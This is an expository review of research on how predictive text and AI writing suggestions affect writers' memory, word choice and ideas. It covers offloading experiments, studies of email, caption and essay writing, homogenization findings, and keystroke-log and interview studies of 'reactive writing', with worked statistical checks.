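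In every experiment, people remembered the words they had produced better than the words they had read. Psychologists call this the generation effect. It held whether people had to recall the words or pick them out from others, and whether they worked at their own pace or against the clock. It also held whether or not they expected a test, which makes the finding more relevant to email than most of the classroom research. Psychologists have since found the effect with sentences and longer prose.

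The size of the effect depends partly on how researchers measure it. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found evidence that the effect on an individual item looks larger than it is when the same people produce some of the words and read others. One likely reason is that people pay more attention to the words they have to produce and less to the rest. An email written with Smart Compose also mixes typed and accepted words, so the larger difference may be the realistic one for email, even though a memory theorist would want to remove the distortion.

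In some later experiments, people who had produced the second word of a pair remembered that word better but learned less about how it related to the first. So producing every phrase of a message may not give a person a better grasp of the whole.

The experiment resembles writing with predictive text, where the writer either finds the next word or sees it on the screen. But the participants didn't have to decide what to say. They could turn "rapid" and "f" into "fast" by searching their memory, without forming a view about anything. The comparison also slightly understates the thinking involved in using predictive text, because a person who accepts a suggestion has usually at least checked that it fits, whereas Slamecka and Graf's readers only had to read.

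A modest prediction about memory does apply to email. Suppose Maria writes to Tom, "I can send you the budget figures by Friday." She should be somewhat more likely to remember the promise if she typed it herself than if she accepted "by Friday" from the software. Remembering it matters because Tom might ask her about it. Forgetting that she wrote "please let me know if you have any questions" would do her no harm.

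### Relying on a tool to remember

While the generation effect concerns single words, experiments on cognitive offloading test how people manage a larger task once the tool is gone. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) gave students a tablet that showed a grid with 12 pictures of everyday objects. The students had to rebuild the arrangement in a second window, and could see only one window at a time. They could look back at the original as often as they liked, which saved them from memorising it. After 20 grids and some other tasks, they had to rebuild the grids from memory.

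In the first experiment, half of the 172 students had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original, while the other half could look back freely. Those who had to wait looked back less often (2.3 times per grid instead of 3.6) and memorised more at each look. They took longer to copy the grid, 55 seconds compared with 49, even without counting the enforced waits. In the surprise memory test, they put an average of 7.1 of the 12 objects in the right place, compared with 5.9 for the other group.

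The students who had to wait may have used the two seconds to rehearse what they had seen. In the third experiment, with another 172 participants, the researchers controlled the offloading directly, which avoids this problem. They let half the students copy as many objects at a time as they wanted, and made the others go back to the original for every object. They also told half of each group in advance that a memory test was coming. The table gives the average number of objects, out of 12, that students later put in the right place.

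| | Not told about the test | Told about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose how much to memorise | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Had to look back for every object | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Students who relied on the screen for everything and had no other reason to remember the objects remembered very little. Students who relied on it just as heavily but wanted to remember the objects did more than twice as well, nearly matching those who had been free to choose, though they took about 45 seconds per grid instead of 35. The tool had removed the need to learn without preventing it, so students learned much only when they had another reason to.

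Meyerhoff's *Cognitive Offloading Impairs Memory Accuracy in an Intention Offloading Task* describes a further experiment, in which 384 people had to remember to do things later. Offloading again made their memory less accurate.

Someone answering email is like the students who didn't know about the test. Maria has no reason to memorise her reply, and if she leaves its wording to the software she will probably remember less of it. That seldom matters, because the email program keeps a copy. The more serious worry is that she may also not work out her reason for refusing. The experiments with grids cannot settle this, because the original arrangement was always correct and a student could copy it without thinking and still get the right answer, whereas an excuse suggested by the software can be false.

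Defenders can point to a later experiment by the same researchers, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2023), who gave people a memory task that allowed offloading and a second memory task to do alongside it. When looking back took no extra time, people offloaded more and did better on the second task. They also offloaded more when they had the second task than when they didn't. This is good evidence that offloading frees mental capacity that people can use, as the limited-capacity theory predicts. But the experimenters chose what people would use that capacity for, whereas Maria may well use hers on the next message.

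## Experiments comparing texts written with and without suggestions

Researchers can test the critics' claim more directly by comparing the same kind of text written with and without suggestions. They have done this with emails, chat messages, image captions and essays. The results are better evidence about word choice than about how people come up with ideas.

### Phrase suggestions in email

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) reports the experiment closest to everyday email. Its 156 participants each wrote four emails, in which they sent birthday wishes to a manager, asked a former colleague for a job reference, asked a city office about a new ID card and confirmed a job interview. They wrote one email without suggestions. For the other three, a list of one, three or six phrases of up to four words appeared at the cursor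 whenever the writer paused for a quarter of a second. The phrases came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had trained further on about 236,000 emails from the energy company Enron.

When a list of suggestions appeared, participants accepted and kept one only 14.8 percent of the time. But lists appeared so often that the software still supplied a large part of each email.

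| Phrases shown at once | Acceptance rate | Words in the email | Words from suggestions | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.0 | – | 196 seconds |
| One | 10% | 44.6 | 14.7 | 188 seconds |
| Three | 15% | 48.0 | 21.5 | 209 seconds |
| Six | 19% | 47.2 | 19.7 | 247 seconds |

Six suggestions made people significantly slower than one suggestion or none. The other differences in time could easily be due to chance, including the eight seconds people seemed to save with a single suggestion, the arrangement most like Smart Compose. The software wrote about a third of the email without saving a measurable amount of time, partly because people needed 2.4 seconds on average to read and accept a single suggestion, and 5.5 seconds to choose from six.

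The suggestions also changed which phrases people used. In the birthday emails, phrases containing "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common when people wrote unaided, while phrases from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common when they had suggestions. Both kinds are stock phrases that take little thought. For the interview emails, people were told that they had just spoken to the candidate on the phone. When they wrote unaided, they were 10 to 12 times as likely to use phrases that referred to earlier contact, such as "we just spoke on". With suggestions, they more often used "let me know if you have any questions". They seem to have replaced a detail of the particular situation with a phrase that would fit almost any email.

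Buschek and colleagues chose these examples from phrases ranked by how much their frequency differed, so the ratios describe striking cases rather than the usual effect. They also counted only exact four-word sequences, so someone who left out "we just spoke on" may have mentioned the call in other words.

People writing in a foreign language used more suggested words, about 21 per email compared with 14 for native speakers. When shown one suggestion at a time, non-native speakers were slightly faster than when they wrote unaided (215 seconds instead of 234) and native speakers slightly slower (148 instead of 140), but this contrast was not statistically significant. The limited-capacity theory would predict such a contrast, because finding words is harder in a foreign language and help with wording should therefore free more attention. Buschek and colleagues note that non-native speakers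 may also accept more suggestions because they find it harder to spot the bad ones.

Most participants still felt a sense of authorship over their emails, but those who accepted more suggestions felt it less. About 49 percent thought the suggestions had influenced their wording, and 41 percent thought they had influenced the content. The second figure is some evidence against the view that the software supplies only empty phrases. Participants generally saw the influence as a benefit, and 22 percent praised the suggestions as inspiration.

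### Sentences, whole drafts and one-tap replies

Longer suggestions replace more of the writer's own work. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 120 people to act as staff for elected politicians and answer three emails from constituents about subjects such as health insurance and climate change. A third of them wrote unaided, a third could request suggested sentences, and a third could request a complete draft. The suggestions came from GPT-3. Another 1,000 people then rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were.

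| | Unaided | Sentence suggestions | Complete drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for all three replies | 16.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Share of the text that the writer produced | 100% | 49% | 24% |
| Length of a reply | 116 words | 91 words | 88 words |
| Readers' rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

People with sentence suggestions saved no measurable time, even though the software wrote half of their text. They spent almost four minutes choosing between suggestions. They also had to plan the reply themselves, and they kept a stronger sense of having written it. People with complete drafts mostly edited. They sent 31 of 120 replies without changing a word and completely discarded only two drafts.

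Both kinds of help made the replies more than a fifth shorter. Readers did not find the shorter replies any less helpful, and they preferred the ones based on complete drafts. The shorter replies may have left out ideas, or, as Fu and colleagues suggest, the unaided writers may simply have been wordy. The ratings are poor evidence about thinking, because readers gave unedited GPT-3 drafts 0.62, slightly more than they gave replies people wrote unaided.

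One participant who had sentence suggestions complained that most of them began with "I agree!" This complaint bears more directly on judgement, because agreement in a politician's reply to a voter is a political position, and the writer sees it before weighing the voter's request. The experiment could not show how much this matters, because the participants were playing a role and had no position of their own to work out. On average, they were neutral about whether either kind of suggestion had given them arguments they had not thought of.

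Reply suggestions determine the whole message, but their influence seems to end with that message. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested them in live chat, where people answer each other within seconds, so the results may not fully apply to email. In their first experiment, 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue, and the researchers randomly assigned who could use Google's suggested replies. These replies made up 14.3 percent of all messages, and people who could use them sent 10.2 percent more messages per minute.

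In the second experiment, each of 291 pairs saw Google's suggestions, only positive ones, only negative ones or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative in tone than those with positive suggestions or Google's. When the researchers analysed only what people had written themselves, the differences almost vanished. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), Mieczkowski and colleagues had similarly found that suggested replies were more positive than human messages, but that people who saw them did not become more positive in their own writing.

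Tapping "Sounds great!" doesn't seem to change how a person writes afterwards, which supports the defenders, at least on tone. But Hohenstein and colleagues found one indirect effect. People whose partners used more suggested replies wrote more positively themselves, even in messages they composed unaided, presumably because their partners sounded friendlier.

Phrase suggestions may influence more of a text because they appear in the middle of the writer's own sentences. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) had people write restaurant reviews with suggested phrases that leaned either positive or negative. Those who saw the positive phrases wrote more positive reviews. A review's tone conveys its verdict, so the suggestions changed what people told their readers. Other experiments have tested whether suggestions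 also change what writers believe. Everyone in the restaurant review experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how far either set of phrases moved people from what they would have written unaided.

### Captions typed on a phone

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos added that comparison in their next experiment, reported in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020). They asked 109 people to use their phones to write captions for 12 photographs each, with a bonus for the most specific and accurate captions. Everyone wrote four captions with no suggestions, four with three suggested words always visible above the keyboard, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the software rated them fairly likely to be right.

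The researchers called a word predictable if the software would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions, so they could compare the texts directly. The software was trained on a large collection of captions but had no access to the photographs, so it suggested what people usually write at that point in a caption.

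Captions written without suggestions averaged 14.6 words, of which 6.7 were unpredictable. Those written with suggestions always visible averaged 13.9 words, of which 5.6 were unpredictable. Captions written with suggestions therefore had about one fewer unpredictable word each, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 1.6.

Arnold and colleagues propose two explanations. A writer may accept a suggested word in place of a more exact one, such as "man" for "hitter" in a caption for a picture of a baseball game. Or the suggestion may lead the writer to skip a word. Someone who means to type "a tennis player is swinging his racket on a green tennis court" might reach "on a", see "tennis" suggested and tap it, leaving out "green". In 69 percent of the captions that people wrote unaided, the software would have offered at least one chance to skip a word this way. The researchers also found signs that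 people used fewer adjectives, especially colours, when suggestions were always visible. They thought of these explanations only after seeing the results, so the explanations still need a separate test.

The missing "green" is a small example of what critics fear, because the writer, unlike the software, could see the colour of the court. Yet the experiment doesn't show that the writer failed to notice it. Leaving it out may have been a sensible choice, since the instructions asked for concise captions. Nobody rated whether the shorter captions described the pictures less well.

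Suggestions also had clear benefits. About 17 percent of the unaided captions contained a typing error, compared with 6 percent of those written with suggestions always visible. Slow typists became faster, but the gain was smaller for people who normally typed faster. Participants also rated the task as about one point less mentally demanding on a seven-point scale. If this left them more attention for content, as the limited-capacity theory predicts, they didn't use it to add detail, since their captions became plainer.

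When the researchers hid the less confident suggestions, captions averaged 13.4 words and still had almost one fewer unpredictable word each than captions written without suggestions. This matters for email because Smart Compose also uses a confidence threshold. However, the threshold in the experiment was loose, set so that suggestions would appear about half the time.

### Smart Compose in a 25-minute essay

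An experiment with Google's Smart Compose produced a very different result. In *The Unexpected Effects of Google Smart Compose on Open-Ended Writing Tasks*, Cummings, Le and colleagues (2024) recruited 119 people at an American university to write for 25 minutes on whether luck or hard work matters more for success. They wrote on laptops in Google Docs, which has Smart Compose as Gmail does, and were randomly assigned to have it on or off. Technical problems spoiled five essays, leaving 59 written without Smart Compose and 55 with it.

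The researchers compared the essays on length, sentence length, grammatical complexity, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading and how closely the sentences were connected, and found no significant difference on any of these. They concluded that people write the same amount with or without Smart Compose and that their essays are almost indistinguishable.

Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there is none, and the published averages make it possible to work out how much weaker. The unaided essays had 595.6 words on average, with a standard deviation of 190.4. The essays written with Smart Compose had 585.9, with a standard deviation of 205.1. The difference is −9.7 words. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the experiment, is

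√(190.4² / 59 + 205.1² / 55) ≈ 37 words.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that distance on either side:

−9.7 ± 1.98 × 37.1 ≈ −83 to +64 words.

This range runs from about 14 percent shorter to 11 percent longer than an unaided essay of 596 words. A large effect on length, such as the loss of a quarter of the essay, is therefore unlikely, but a loss of 50 or 60 words, enough for an example or an objection, is still possible. With this many essays, the researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least about 104 words.

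Even a much larger experiment with the same measures would not show whether Smart Compose affected people's ideas. One student might argue that hard work matters most and use her grandmother's shop as an example, while another makes the same claim and fills the space with familiar remarks about never giving up. Their essays could have the same length, average sentence length and reading level. Cummings and colleagues did not count the points in each essay, judge the reasoning or check whether different essays used the same examples.

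Writing with a varied vocabulary can still be repetitive. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitiveness in AI writing, compared emails by current language models with real emails from Enron. Every model used a more varied vocabulary than the Enron staff. But Mistral Large, which ranked in the middle for vocabulary, opened its texts in similar ways.

Word count also reflects writing speed in this experiment, because everyone wrote for the same 25 minutes. If the tool saved much time, people using it should have written more. The result therefore counts against Google's promise of faster writing as much as it counts against the critics, although people might have used any time they saved to think or revise.

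Smart Compose may also have done too little to have much effect. It made about 68 suggestions per essay, or one for every eight or nine words. Writers accepted 32 unchanged, edited 14 and rejected 22. They spent 12.4 seconds on all of them, less than one percent of the session. Accepted suggestions took up the most time in total, and Cummings and colleagues infer that people think hardest about these. But there were also more of them. Dividing the time by the number gives about 0.23 seconds for each accepted suggestion and the same for each edited one. That may be enough time to recognise the words one was about to type, but hardly enough to consider an alternative.

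### Why captions changed and essays did not

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Captions in Arnold and colleagues' experiment were about 5 percent shorter when suggestions were always visible, a change well within the range that Cummings and colleagues' results allow. The caption experiment was also better at detecting small effects, because it had 1,308 texts and the researchers could compare what each person wrote with and without suggestions. In the essay experiment, each person wrote only one essay, either with or without suggestions, and natural differences of several hundred words between people's essays could hide a modest effect on length.

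The experiments also used different measures. The main finding about captions concerns words that the software would not have predicted. Nobody checked for such words in the essays, so the essays may have become more predictable too.

The software had more opportunity to influence the writing in some tasks than in others. A caption is one sentence about something the writer can see, and the keyboard's software was trained only on captions. People writing an essay about luck can draw on their own lives, which a general-purpose tool can't predict well. Arnold and colleagues doubt that their results extend to explanation or persuasion, or even to descriptions longer than a sentence.

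The device probably matters too. Typing on a phone is slow, so tapping a whole word is tempting, and the suggestion bar in the experiment offered new words after every tap. The laptop users could type quickly and mostly saw no suggestions.

Email lies between the two. A 45-word message is closer in length to a caption than to an essay, and people often write it on a phone. Email programs can also predict more of a message than of an essay, because they have the subject line and the previous message. But many emails contain something only the writer knows, like Maria's reason for refusing to present Tom's survey, and the software has no more access to that than the caption keyboard had to the picture.

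Different kinds of help can also have opposite effects on length. Fu and colleagues' sentence suggestions shortened replies by 22 percent, a larger reduction than the essay experiment's results would allow for Smart Compose. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that access to an AI writing tool made petitions about 54 words longer, where the median had been 110, and made their vocabulary more varied.

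### Effects on the quality of an argument

Human judgements of reasoning come closer to what critics are concerned about. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), 131 people each wrote three argumentative texts of at least 250 words while supervised over Zoom: one unaided, one with suggested sentences and one with suggested paragraphs. GPT-3 supplied five suggestions whenever they pressed Tab. Two raters scored each text from 1 to 7, considering how well it answered the question, how concise it was and how good its arguments were.

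Suggested sentences lowered the average score by 0.29 points, while suggested paragraphs raised it by 0.18. The paper's summary reports only that sentence suggestions "did not significantly improve" quality, omitting that quality fell significantly. The authors suspect that people lost track of their argument as they switched between writing and judging isolated sentences.

This is the clearest result in the critics' favour in these experiments, because it concerns the argument and not just the vocabulary, and because the harm came from help that continues a writer's own text. However, the effect was small, and its margin of error runs from about 0.03 to 0.55 points on a seven-point scale, so the true loss could be trivial. The result also conflicts with the experiment on replies to constituents, where sentence suggestions did not lower the ratings. Participants reported about the same workload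 in all three conditions, which supports neither the explanation about switching nor the defenders' hope that suggestions free the mind for other things.

Texts written with suggested paragraphs scored better, but as with complete email drafts, some of the improvement came from GPT-3 rather than the writer. People who did not write regularly gained the most, at 0.53 points, while professional writers showed no significant gain. On a 20-point scale, participants' sense of owning the text fell by 5.7 points with suggested paragraphs and by 3.7 with suggested sentences.

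Dhillon and colleagues also claim that quality dropped when people went back to writing unaided after working with suggested paragraphs. They take this as a sign of over-reliance, but their design can't rule out tiredness or fading interest. People wrote unaided either first or straight after the task with suggested paragraphs, and the researchers found that first texts generally scored best, whatever help people had.

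### Stronger models and more similar writing

The systems in these experiments were far weaker than those email users have in late 2026. GPT-2's text often drifted off topic, and a quarter of Buschek and colleagues' participants complained about the quality of its suggestions. The caption keyboard used a small network trained for one task. Even the GPT-3 models used for the constituents' replies and the argumentative texts are several generations old.

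The findings about speed are the most outdated. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) used GPT-4o, a much stronger model than those in earlier experiments, though newer models have since surpassed it. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four texts of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. About half of the participants saw gray suggestions of up to ten words at the cursor, much as in Gmail. The suggestions cut the average time for a text from 278 to 180 seconds in India and from 232 to 161 seconds in the United States. Accepted suggestions made up 53 percent of the Indian participants' texts and 42 percent of the Americans'.

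It isn't clear whether better suggestions should worry critics more or less. A strong model is more likely to offer what the writer already had in mind, in which case the writer loses nothing by accepting it. But a plausible suggestion can also stop the writer from looking for something better, which a bad one is less likely to do because it is easy to reject. Arnold and colleagues expected better predictions to influence content more.

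Agarwal and colleagues looked for that influence by measuring how alike people's texts became. They used a program to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then calculated the similarity between pairs of lists. Identical texts would score 1. Indian and American texts on the same topic scored 0.48 on average without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Indian texts moved further toward the Americans' natural style than American texts did toward the Indians'. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats thousands of pairs as separate evidence, although they come from only 118 people.

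The most striking result came from the leave requests, where the researchers trained a program to tell from the text whether an Indian or an American had written it. The program was right for 83 percent of the emails written unaided but only 60 percent of those written with suggestions, barely better than the 55 percent expected from always guessing the larger group. With only 118 emails, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a fall of 23 points is hard to dismiss. Better grammar did not explain the wider convergence, since suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both countries.

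Two other experiments also found that help from a language model can make people's writing more alike. In one by Padmakumar and He, described in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), people wrote argumentative essays alone or with one of two language models. Essays written with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, were more alike in wording and content. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a language model made individual stories better but also more similar to one another. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of research papers, summarises both experiments and says that such work gives "partial support" to the claim that AI makes writing more uniform.

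However, uniform writing is not the same as reduced thinking. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that texts can become alike in their claims, themes and examples or merely in their phrasing. A hundred people who all open their emails with "I hope this email finds you well" haven't lost any ideas, but if they all give the same reason for opposing a plan, some of them may have stopped looking for their own.

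In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, suggestions had little effect on what people chose to write about, but more effect on how they described it. The software's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet 14 percent of Indian participants chose Christmas with suggestions and 13 percent without. No Indian participant named sushi unaided, and with suggestions it appeared in only three of 36 texts. Indians who wrote about Diwali unaided mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their families, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The researchers picked out these descriptions of Diwali by hand, but the loss they describe is one of content as well as style.

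The most common suggestions for the leave requests were fragments such as "finds you well" and "request a two-week", the sort of phrases the defenders have in mind. These could account for much of the similarity between the emails. Participants also had to explain why they needed to be away, and comparing those reasons would have better tested whether suggestions had displaced any thinking. But Agarwal and colleagues closely read only the texts about food, festivals and public figures.

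## Recordings and interviews that follow the writer at work

Two people can send the same refusal even if one searched for an honest reason and the other accepted the first excuse the software suggested. The email doesn't show this difference, so researchers have to observe the writing as it happens. A few groups have done this with people who were offered phrase suggestions, and critics of predictive text get their most detailed evidence from these recordings. The main studies used film reviews, opinion posts and student essays, not email.

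### Logs, replays and thinking aloud

Keystroke-logging software records and timestamps every insertion, deletion and cursor movement. Researchers then match parts of the record to the processes in Flower and Hayes's model. *IRIS* (2026), which describes a tool for looking back over a document's history, counts a long pause before a burst of text as planning, fast typing with few pauses as translating, and a stretch with more than three deletions as reviewing. These are only rules of thumb. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) points out that a pause can accompany several mental activities and that a writer can review a sentence without changing it. If Maria stops for four seconds after typing "because", the log can't show whether she is looking for her reason, choosing a tactful phrase or reading a suggestion.

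Researchers therefore also ask writers what they were thinking. Some have people think aloud as they write, which captures the steps that lead to a decision. Others play back a recording of the session afterwards and ask about particular moments, which tells them more about the final decision. In a think-aloud pilot for *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat and colleagues found that writers forgot to speak and, when reminded, stopped writing to explain themselves. The researchers then asked people simply to talk to themselves. Playback avoids the interruption but relies on memory, and with either method people can report only the influences they noticed.

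### Ideas, wording and typing

For the main study, Bhat and colleagues asked 14 amateur writers in India to watch and review two films, the first without suggestions and the second with them. All of them spoke English as a second language but had gone to school in it. The suggestions appeared whenever the writer paused for 0.3 seconds. They came from GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on either favourable or hostile film reviews.

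Some suggestions only saved typing, as when a writer typed "per" and the software completed the intended word, "perception". Others changed the wording, as when a writer who had "warm and funny" in mind saw "heartwarming" and wrote "funny and heartwarming". Suggestions also gave writers ideas, even when the writers disagreed with what was suggested. When the software offered "but the writing is also pretty good", one writer rejected the opinion but took up the topic, and wrote that "the writing of the film was weird".

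A suggestion from the software could lead a writer to think more. One participant had typed "The protagonists" and was going to describe them in general terms when the software offered "were different from each other". The participant agreed, and went on to explain that the protagonists differed in every part of life, not just in skin colour.

The researchers often saw writers replace their own wording with a suggested phrase, but never saw anyone replace an existing idea with a suggested one. This supports the defenders' view, but only when writers already know what to say. Those who didn't know were much more open to suggestions. One accepted an idea because "I didn't know where to go after the first sentence".

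Half-formed ideas were easier to lose. A writer who saw an unrelated suggestion while forming a thought reported that "I lose that thought which I was going with". The finding that nobody abandoned an idea may therefore cover only ideas complete enough for the writer to describe. Galbraith's theory would predict the loss of ideas that are still forming, but such losses leave little trace in a recording or an interview.

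Writers did judge the suggestions, checking them against their opinion of the film, the facts, their plan for the review, the text so far and what they were about to type. One rejected a phrase about special effects because the film had none. But checking one thing could distract them from another. The same writer believed that a review should open with the plot. Soon after they began, the software offered "this is one of the worst movies I have ever seen". The writer was so intent on disagreeing that they wrote "This is a pretty good movie" and only later noticed that they had abandoned their plan.

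Suggestions that flatly contradicted the writer's opinion mostly annoyed the writer. Suggestions that were only somewhat more positive or negative than the writer's view were more likely to change the tone of the review, although one participant kept toning them down. If the same holds for email, slightly wrong suggestions are a bigger risk than absurd ones.

The study was designed to observe many kinds of behaviour, and it can't show how common each one is. Everyone reviewed one film unaided and then a different film with suggestions, so practice or the film itself might explain some of the differences between a person's two reviews. Suggestions also appeared more often than they do in a product like Smart Compose, which doesn't show low-confidence suggestions.

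### The three steps of reactive writing

Advait Bhat, who led that study, continued the work with other researchers in *Reactive Writers*. They asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write a post for an imitation Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. When a writer stopped typing for about two seconds, a suggestion from a GPT-3 model appeared at the cursor. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side, chosen at random for each person. Immediately after the session, an interviewer replayed it, stopping at the suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking. From the answers, the researchers worked out a three-step sequence.

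They call the first step "attention capture". Participants began much as the classic theories describe, by recalling their own experiences and things they had read. Then they paused to work out a sentence, and the software, which uses a pause as its cue, offered a suggestion. One participant was still trying to "frame a sentence in my mind" when the suggestion appeared. Another described what happened next: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

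The next step is "agreement-governed inclusion", in which the writer keeps a suggestion if they broadly agree with it. Participants often set a low standard for agreement. One person accepted sentences because they didn't contradict what was coming next, and others were impressed by the polished prose. A participant who had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted one criticism after another because "they weren't wrong!" Two came to trust the assistant so much that they began pressing Tab before reading the whole sentence.

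In the last step, "post-hoc personalization", writers shortened the accepted text, changed its tone or added examples from their lives, but usually kept its main point. One person accepted a general statement that social media connects people around the world, then used personal experience to justify it. This takes thought, but the thinking starts from the software's claim. The researchers summarize this as a change in the writer's question from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this suggestion?"

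The difference between these questions matters for an email like Maria's. She can reject "I have a prior commitment" because it's false. But if the software offers "I have too much on this week", she may well accept it, since she is busy. Asking whether she agrees would screen out a false reason but not a true but minor one that hides her real objection. Similarly, one participant shared the assistant's critical view of social media and accepted its arguments, but said afterwards, "I probably would've given a different reason".

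Participants nonetheless felt in control because they could always reject or change the text. One said the assistant had not influenced them at all, because they had turned down some of its suggestions. But seeing a suggestion can steer a person's thoughts even when they are free to reject it.

The interviews also have weaknesses. All 19 participants had the assistant, so there were no unaided writers to compare them with. Interviewers asked questions such as "What did this suggestion make you think?", which assume that the suggestion made the writer think something. The theory is hard to refute, because Bhat and colleagues count accepting, editing and arguing against a suggestion all as reactions to it. Two participants wrote more forcefully against the assistant's position because its suggestions irritated them, so the software influenced what they wrote about but hardly stopped them thinking.

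### Time and topics in 1,291 sessions

To look for the same pattern on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs from an earlier experiment on opinion change, which had used a similar assistant and the same topic. Of the 1,291 sessions they kept, 462 had no AI assistant, 423 had one that favoured social media, and 406 had one that criticised it.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
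|---|---|---|
| Average time on the post | 269 seconds | 248 to 250 seconds |
| Median time on the post | 237 seconds | 213 seconds |
| Average share of the text accepted from the software | – | about 31% |
| Time a suggestion was on screen | 72 seconds (simulated) | 109 to 112 seconds |

On average, people took about 31 percent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. The time saved is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 2 to 38 seconds across the two groups.

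To estimate how long people spent evaluating suggestions, the researchers used the unaided writers' pauses to calculate how long suggestions would have been on their screens, which came to 72 seconds. In the groups with the assistant, suggestions were visible for 109 to 112 seconds. The researchers attribute the difference, which they put at 37 to 42 seconds (the rounded figures give 37 to 40), to evaluating suggestions. They regard this as a minimum, because people may also have read suggestions during pauses they would otherwise have spent planning.

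The estimate assumes that people paused for longer because they were judging the suggestions. They may also have spent some of that time thinking about an idea that a suggestion had prompted, or waiting for the next one. The log records all three as time without typing. Still, people with the assistant had shorter sessions and spent a larger share of them not typing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the assistant only saved them keystrokes.

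The analysis of topics bears more directly on idea generation. The researchers used language models to sort the posts and the suggestions into 20 topics, such as mental health or contact with friends and family, and treated each topic as a rough stand-in for an idea. They then compared the odds that a person wrote about a topic after seeing at least one suggestion on it with the odds if they had seen none. Odds differ from probabilities:

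odds = probability / (1 − probability).

People who saw a suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it as people who didn't. Suppose that 20 percent of people would write about bullying without seeing a suggestion on it. Their odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.97 gives odds of 0.99, or a probability of about 50 percent.

Part of this increase is automatic, because accepting a sentence about bullying adds that topic to the post. The researchers repeated the calculation using only the text that people had typed themselves. The odds were then 1.65 times as high, which would raise the same 20 percent to about 29 percent. Each additional suggestion on a topic was also associated with about two more typed words on it. This result matters more to the dispute because it suggests that the assistant affected what people went on to write in their own words.

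### Whether the topic or the suggestion came first

This inference has a serious problem because the assistant bases its suggestions on what the person has already typed. If someone begins a post with "My nephew was bullied online", the software will probably continue with something about bullying. The log then contains a suggestion and a post about bullying, although the writer raised the topic. The calculation includes this case because it adds up topics and suggestions over the whole session, regardless of which came first. So some of the link, even the 1.65 for self-written text, may reflect the writer's influence on the software.

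The logs contain the timestamps needed for a better test. Researchers could measure how often writers took up a topic that a suggestion had raised before they did. Bhat and colleagues report no model that does this, and they acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

Random assignment solves part of the problem, because the writers' existing interests can't explain an overall difference between the groups. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. The assistants must therefore have changed what the finished posts were about.

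It's less clear how much the suggestions changed the text that people typed themselves. In the critical group, 18.6 percent of the suggestions and 14.5 percent of the finished text concerned addiction and distraction. Words that people typed themselves on this topic made up 7.5 percent of the finished text. Across both groups and all 20 topics, people wrote most in their own words about the topics the assistant suggested most often. But some topics are popular with both people and language models, which would produce part of that pattern even if the suggestions had no influence.

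The interviews help establish whether a writer had an idea before the suggestion appeared. One participant said, "I wouldn't have thought of these things like 'misinformation' or 'hate speech' by myself." In the film-review study, recordings of writers talking before a suggestion appeared sometimes gave separate evidence of what they had planned to write. These cases make it plausible that suggestions introduce ideas, but they don't show how often this happens.

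Applying the results to email requires further caution. The researchers made the assistant one-sided so that its influence would be easier to see, and they say their strongest conclusions concern opinionated systems. They think attention capture may extend to more neutral tools. The task also asked for an opinion, which many participants had to work out as they wrote. The results are therefore more relevant to an email in which the writer is still deciding what to say than to one that confirms an appointment, particularly if the tool suggests reasons.

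### The time it takes to read a suggestion

Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), researchers at Meta, estimated a much smaller delay from suggestions in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*. They had nine people type 42 set sentences on a keyboard, with and without inline suggestions, and compared the times in 3,968 cases where a person typed the same character at the same point under both conditions. A suggestion delayed the next keystroke by an average of 21 milliseconds. The delay was about 9 milliseconds if the suggestion matched the sentence and 50 if it didn't, and longer suggestions caused no more delay than short ones.

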